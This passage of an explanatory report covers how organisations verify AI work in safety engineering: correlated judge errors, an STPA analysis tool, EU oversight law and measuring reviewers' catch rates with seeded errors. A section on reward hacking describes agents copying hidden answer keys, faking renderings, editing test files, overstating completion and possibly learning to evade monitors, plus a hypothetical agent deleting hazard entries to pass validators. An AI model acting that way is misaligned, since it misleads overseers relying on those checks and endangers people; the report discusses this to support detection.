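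The researchers scored the tool by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. It scored 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model shown both texts at once. Much of the gain came from rejecting fewer faithful specifications. In one language, the tool caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, while a single model with a list of common mismatches caught 95.9%. A safety engineer might prefer the single model there, since a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm. With the strongest model as judge, a variant of the tool did no better than the single model with the list.

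Some mismatches are easier to find by calculation. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes checks that put numbers into a formal statement or look for proofs that are valid only because the statement is empty. For example, "The valve closes whenever the water is both above 90°C and below 80°C" is true of any valve, because the condition never occurs. These checks found mistakes that every AI judge had missed, but they work only on statements that allow such calculations or have complete proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that no AI translator can always determine when it should refuse to turn ordinary mathematics into a formal statement. Someone therefore still has to compare the result with what the author meant.

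### Rules, tests and simulations

A rule can check whether every failure rate matches the manufacturer's data, and a simulation can test how a system behaves. An engineer could simulate the tank with its sensor stuck at 60°C and see whether the pressure stays within limits. The result applies only to the faults someone chose to simulate, and it depends on how well the simulation matches the real tank.

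A passed test can also be weaker evidence than it looks, as in the experiment with hidden defects. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends checking that the test ran on the right version of the work and exercised the behaviour that matters. An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. In one set of trials, four models made a total of 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions solved the task according to an external check.

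### A second opinion from another model

Many safety questions require judgment, which no rule can supply. A second AI model can give an opinion on such questions, and if it is right often enough, adding it seems like a cheap way to catch errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they fail on the same cases, both will miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate m and a correlation r between the misses,

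share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

For 1,000 errors and m = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.24 | 32 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

The middle rows use correlations that researchers have measured between AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

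9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong roughly 9% of the time.

Kohli's figures may exaggerate the problem for engineering. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different models helped somewhat, with an average correlation of 0.24 between them, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their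 training.

People and software can share blind spots too. The totals from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding a tester's approval to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. For the tank alarm, an independent pressure reading would probably help more than having a third model read the same log.

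### An STPA tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) describes a tool that combines several of these checks. Its developers applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the AI model, the software checks and the engineer as controllers that could each act unsafely. They found hazards such as emailing a report that still contains errors, or letting an altered system description influence the analysis. They used the results to write eight rules for running the tool, alongside 21 rules for the analyses it writes.

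When the tool analyses another system, the AI model first proposes the controllers and their control actions. The software then creates four slots for each action, one for each way it can be unsafe under STPA: the controller does not take it, takes it when doing so is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. A tank controller that can open and close the gas valve gets eight slots. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

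This prevents the model from skipping a slot unnoticed, but if the model never lists a controller, such as the maintenance worker, that controller gets no slots. Entries marked "not applicable" also need checking. In one test, a model's answers broke off early in eight slots, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable.

Eight validators then check the draft for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. They would flag "the relief valve shall open at an adequate pressure" as vague, but they could pass "the relief valve shall open at 3 bar" even if the tank bursts at 2 bar.

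The tool can also run the same analysis through several models and show the engineer where their results differ. An early version matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. The current version counts shared words, so it would treat "gas valve stays open" and "burner keeps heating" as unrelated. A comparison based on meaning matched 43 to 61 percentage points more items, which suggests that many of the reported disagreements are only differences in wording.

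Finally, an export gate blocks the PDF and email versions until the validators find no errors or the engineer records a reason for overriding them. The engineer can always read the draft, including its errors.

The developers tested the rules with 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. The 21 rules for writing analyses raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no significant difference. When the tool analysed its own design, two strong models together recovered all eight rules for running it, but a weaker pair recovered only three.

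The evaluation has serious gaps, which the developers report openly. An early trial suggested that stricter instructions made the tool recover more of the eight rules, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the trial. They measured recovery by searching for key phrases, and an AI judge's results matched that search only moderately (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most importantly, no practising safety engineers scored the analyses. The results show that the rules improved what the tool writes, but they don't show that it finds more real hazards.

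### Judging an AI's argument

A person who reads an AI reviewer's opinion still has to decide whether to believe it. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on how well non-experts do this. Each question had two possible answers and covered law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In one experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each. The model was right 75% of the time when asked directly, while the participants were right 71% of the time after questioning it. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

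In the other experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions, doing about 20 minutes of online research on each after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to help.

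Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have confirmed one true claim in its argument and then trusted the conclusion. An engineer could likewise confirm a relief valve's stated pressure rating and then accept the claim that the tank cannot rupture. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer were also right 73% of the time, and the best two outscored all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better.

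These models are now old, and a safety engineer would know far more about a tank than the participants knew about Lojban. But stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A sensible precaution is to ask one model to argue that the alarm is real and another to argue that the sensor is faulty, so that the operator sees both cases before choosing.

### When the result hides how the agent got it

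An agent can pass a check without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in how the task is scored. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, measures this behavior, called reward hacking. Its December 2026 results cover 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

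Such rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's tests but 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither figure predicts how often an agent would cheat on a hazard analysis.

The examples show why inspecting the finished work may not be enough. An agent can copy a correct answer from a hidden answer key, or use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The copied answer is identical to one the agent worked out, but it gives no reason to trust the agent on the next task, which may have no key. Similarly, an agent told to clear every validator error in a hazard analysis could delete the entries that cause the errors, and the draft would then pass the export gate with fewer hazards listed.

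Software can catch some of this by looking at what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks on which they could cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. An AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Subtler cheating may be harder to catch. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. For the hazard analysis, comparing the drafts before and after validation would reveal any deleted entries.

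### What remains for the engineer

Jarmak recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. A script can compare failure rates with a data sheet, so neither an engineer nor an AI model should do it. The engineer's time is better spent on the system description and the specification, because every automated check relies on them without verifying them.

Engineers can also inspect the sensor's position or ask maintenance staff how they isolate the relief valve. Someone has to find out why when automated checks disagree. Even if AI models agree, they may have made the same mistake, so the engineer should still examine the hazards that could kill someone.

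Permission requests should be rare enough for people to read. When the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked people what would justify giving agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions or a way to undo them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the tank, an agent could reformat the hazard table without asking, but an engineer would have to approve any change to the shut-off temperature. The highest pressure the change would allow would appear beside the request.

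## How can an organisation show that its review works?

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must also enable those people to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

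Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only the supplier has an explicit duty about automation bias, although the user organisation controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that suppliers will only add a notice about the bias, similar to the general disclaimer that failed with medical students. They argue that oversight must be effective, so the measures have to reduce the bias in practice.

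A violation would be difficult to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows automation bias. An operator who approved a wrong alarm label may have trusted the software too much, or may have had no evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review and records such as time stamps. An organisation that wants to defend its review therefore needs data on many decisions, preferably ones with known answers.

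These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses in areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Machinery will instead get equivalent requirements under its own regulation, also by August 2028.

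Software that shuts the water tank's gas valve could count as a high-risk safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A chatbot that drafts the tank's hazard analysis is not a component of the tank, so these rules probably do not cover it, even though an omission in its draft could be just as dangerous.

A separate rule applies to decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In a 2023 case about loan decisions that used scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even when an employee can decide otherwise.

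Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A lender therefore needs evidence that its staff actually exercise judgment, not only a job description that allows them to.

### A checklist without a pass mark

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* recommends external audits that examine both the software and the people who check it. The paper also describes common but mistaken assumptions about oversight, such as the belief that reviewers always have the authority to disagree with a system.

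The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns this advice into 39 tick-boxes. Institutions should measure how often reviewers detect errors and override the system, plant simulated anomalies, and audit a sample of decisions. They should also limit each reviewer's workload and periodically test how well people decide without the system.

The checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. The checklist does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an institution could tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers caught only 20% of the errors.

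### Should engineers qualify the tool or the workflow?

Safety standards have long treated engineering software as a possible source of error. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, engineers consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely a later step is to catch it. If they are highly confident that a later step would catch it, they don't need to qualify the tool, which would mean providing evidence that it is suitable for the job. IEC 61508, a more general standard, also has requirements for such tools.

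Newer documents address AI directly. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers AI inside safety functions and AI that helps engineers develop them. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set out requirements for both uses. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, engineers will use the specification alongside existing safety standards. Its volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (ISO/IEC), was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

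Siddique argues that organisations should qualify the whole workflow, including who analyses the system first and how much time they get, and not only the tool. In his reading, the draft of TS 22440 classes AI outputs as correct or incorrect and covers whether people can catch the incorrect ones. A plausible hazard list that omits a hazard would not count as a malfunction, but it could stop the engineer from thinking of that hazard.

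Two identical FMEA tables may deserve different levels of trust if an engineer worked one out independently and merely edited an AI draft of the other. Siddique suggests that safety assessors ask three questions:

- Which arrangement of people and AI produced each part of the analysis?
- If the AI went first, is there evidence that it finds enough hazards for that arrangement to be safe?
- Which hazards came from the AI, and which from an engineer?

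The last question is fairly easy to answer if the software records who first proposed each hazard. The question about the AI's ability is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of hazards for a new system.

Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities but improved it on others. This shows that a tool qualified for one task may be unsuitable for another. It is weaker evidence about workflows because he compares different tasks rather than different ways of organising the same task.

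Testing the tool also has advantages. A supplier can run the same test for hundreds of customers, and an independent laboratory can repeat it. A workflow test applies to a particular team and may no longer be valid if a manager shortens the schedule.

The two tests measure different quantities. With p for the error prevalence and c for the catch rate, and ignoring false overrides,

share of outputs left wrong = p × (1 − c)

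If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. A tool with half that error rate also leaves 2% wrong if reviewers catch only 20% of its errors. A tool test estimates the tool's error rate, p, and a workflow test estimates the share of errors that reviewers catch, c. Engineers who exempt a tool from qualification because they expect a later review to catch its errors are relying on a value of c that somebody should measure.

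A well-designed tool can support the review by showing the engineer what to check. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* must give a confidence level and supporting evidence for each hazard, mark every cited standard for verification, and never present its analysis as ready for certification. The organisation still needs evidence from the workflow to show that the engineer did the checks.

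### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An organisation can measure its own catch rate, c, with seeded errors, as researchers do in experiments. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number required is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m²

Estimating a catch rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). If the true rate is 39%, as in the programming experiment, the same precision takes about 366.

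A control room that seeds 20 errors a month would reach 140 in seven months. An engineer who reviews three hazard analyses a year, each with four seeded errors, would need almost 12 years. A company would therefore have to combine results from many engineers or use old analyses as test material.

Errors in the same analysis also provide less information than the same number spread across separate analyses, because a tired engineer may miss several at once. With four errors per analysis and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number of errors rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 220.

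An organisation can learn little about individual reviewers from combined results. Suppose ten reviewers see 14 seeded errors each, and all ten have a true catch rate of 90%. Each reviewer still has roughly a one in six chance of missing three or more errors and so appearing to catch less than 80%. A manager who disciplined reviewers on this evidence would often be punishing them for bad luck.

The mix of errors matters as much as the number. Suppose a company plants 100 wrong figures and deletes 40 hazards. If its engineers correct 95 figures and restore 10 hazards, the overall catch rate is 105/140, or 75%, but they have found only a quarter of the missing hazards. The company should therefore report the two rates separately.

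The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where the test will not harm anyone or impair the reviewers' performance.

### Blind second review

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. An organisation can look for other kinds by having a second person check a random sample of real outputs.

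The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel review, where each person decides without knowing the other's answer. Sequential review may be adequate for catching mistakes in ordinary work, but parallel review is better for measurement because the second reviewer cannot simply agree with the first. For a tank alarm, the organisation should also hide the software's label from both reviewers, or they may both follow the same wrong suggestion.

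If the second reviewer checks 300 accepted outputs and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for the clean audit of 400 decisions. A batch of 10,000 accepted outputs could then contain about 100 errors. If the second reviewer catches only 60% of the errors in the sample, the upper limit rises to about 1.7%.

The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, a reviewer would check 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 0.3%. If there were only 200 outputs, the reviewer would check 20, and the error rate could still be 13% even if all 20 were correct.

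The EDPS also warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect. It recommends larger samples where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation that does this has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because the sample will contain a larger share of difficult cases than the work as a whole.

### Separating right and wrong overrides

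Blind review also makes override rates informative. Suppose operators override 60 of 1,000 alarm labels and accept the other 940. An auditor uses independent pressure records to check all 60 overrides and a random sample of 300 accepted labels.

| Operator's decision | Labels checked | Auditor's finding | Estimate for all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode the label | 60 of 60 | 36 overrides right, 24 wrong | 36 errors caught, 24 false overrides |
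| Accepted the label | 300 of 940 | 5 labels wrong | About 16 errors missed |

The estimated catch rate is 36 / (36 + 16), or about 70%. The software made about 52 errors, and 40 mistakes remained after review: 16 missed errors and 24 false overrides. The operators therefore reduced the number of mistakes by less than a quarter, which the 6% override rate does not show.

The estimate is still rough because it depends on only five errors in the sample of accepted labels. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 88%. To narrow it, the auditor should check more accepted labels, since all the overrides have already been checked.

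For some decisions, people disagree about when an override is correct. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose supplier considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so a reviewer who follows the supplier's rule would object. Another reviewer might reasonably answer that selecting one more woman would have met the rule. The organisation has to settle such questions before the audit, or the audit will measure which definition the reviewers prefer.

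### Time per case

Time stamps are easy to collect and can reveal approvals made too quickly for a proper review. If opening the pressure log and comparing two readings takes at least 40 seconds, an operator who approved a label after 8 seconds did not make that comparison. A longer time does not prove that the comparison was made, because an operator who took five minutes may have been answering the phone.

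Managers can do the same arithmetic before the work starts. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, an operator can check 160 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If the company assigns 400, the operator has 72 seconds for each, so the company has in effect decided to skip part of the check.

Robodebt, an Australian programme, issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy.

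Time per case is more useful as a warning sign than as a required minimum, which people can meet by leaving a window open while doing something else. If the median falls from three minutes to one after a software update, the organisation should run a fresh set of seeded errors to find out whether the new display has made checking faster or people have stopped checking.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

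None of these measurements shows how many hazards a new analysis has missed. Reviewers can make a rough estimate from two independent lists of hazards, with the capture-recapture method that biologists use to estimate animal populations.

Suppose an engineer lists 40 real hazards and an AI lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The engineer found 24 of the AI's 30 hazards, or 80%. If the engineer found the same share of all hazards, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general,

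estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so about four are missing. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is subject to chance, and the true total could be from 46 to about 55.

The most doubtful assumption is that being on one list makes a hazard no more likely to be on the other. If both lists miss ten further hazards because the system description omits the maintenance worker, the true total is 60, but the estimate is still 50.

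Differences in difficulty have the same effect. Suppose a machine has 30 obvious hazards and 30 obscure ones, and each analyst has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 20% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each list will contain 33 hazards, and about 25.5 will be on both. The estimated total is about 43, and the two lists together contain about 40. The team would believe it had missed two or three hazards when it had missed almost 20.

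Other mistakes push the estimate up. If four shared hazards go unmatched because the analysts worded them differently, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. Spurious hazards that appear on only one list also inflate it. An engineer therefore has to compare the meanings of the entries and remove the invalid ones before calculating the estimate.

The method fails if the engineer reads the AI's list first, because the overlap then includes hazards the engineer copied. Even with separate lists, a team should use the estimate only as a reason to keep looking. If the lists together contain 46 hazards, an estimate of 70 suggests that many are still missing, but an estimate of 47 does not prove that the search is nearly complete.

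### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used planted errors for more than 20 years. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener does not know when this will happen, and learns immediately afterwards whether they caught the fake threat.

The EDPS recommends the approach to keep people attentive when real threats are rare. The approach also produces a steady supply of data on every screener at little cost. But the EDPS gives no figures showing that screeners trained this way catch more real weapons, which are too rare to provide a good test.

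The system can insert a picture that looks artificial or appears in an implausible part of the bag. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may also learn to recognise them, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding an unfamiliar bomb.

Fake threats also far outnumber real ones. If the system inserts a fake in one of every 50 bags and one bag in a million contains a real bomb, a screener will see 20,000 fakes for each real bomb. This probably makes screeners more willing to report what they see, but they may also learn that a suspicious shape is almost certainly a test. The measured catch rate applies only while the fakes continue, and could fall if the airport stopped inserting them.

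An inserted picture tests only whether the screener recognises a threat on the screen. It cannot show whether a colleague would find the object in the bag, or whether staff would respond correctly. To test those steps, an inspector has to carry a dummy weapon through the checkpoint. Such tests are more realistic but take more work, so they produce fewer results to analyse.

The same choice applies in a control room. Planting wrong labels in the alarm queue can measure whether operators recognise a false "sensor fault" label, but only a drill can show whether they have the authority to shut off the gas and whether the valve closes.

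### What should a failed test trigger?

An organisation should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. A single missed error should not count, because reviewers who catch 90% of errors will miss an average of 14 out of 140 seeded errors. If the organisation treats 22 or more misses as a failure, it will raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time and will detect a fall in the catch rate to 80% about 92% of the time.

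After a failure, the organisation first has to protect people from errors that are still getting through. It could require a second reviewer, return to manual decisions or stop using the system. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers the authority to halt a system without fear of punishment when they suspect a wider problem.

The organisation should then recheck the outputs that reviewers have approved since the last successful test. Suppose reviewers have handled 2,000 outputs in that time, and 100 of them (5%) were wrong. A catch rate of 90% would have let about 10 errors through, while a rate of 60% would have let through about 40. Finding these errors in time may prevent some of them from causing harm.

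The organisation then needs to find out why its reviewers missed the seeded errors. They may not have looked, may have checked the wrong thing, or may have seen the problem but been unable to act. More training would help someone who did not recognise a faulty reading, but it would not help an operator who has 72 seconds for each alarm.

The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis for this reason and warns against scapegoating the reviewer. It cites a study of 1,400 professionals who used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests first. Replacing individual reviewers would not fix a problem that comes from the organisation's priorities.

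Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the system. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would halve the number of missed errors. Halving the system's own error rate would do the same and also leave reviewers with fewer errors to correct.

Before normal work resumes, the reviewers should pass another test with new seeded errors, because they will remember the old ones. The organisation should also repeat the test after every significant software update, because the old catch rate may not apply to the new version's mistakes.
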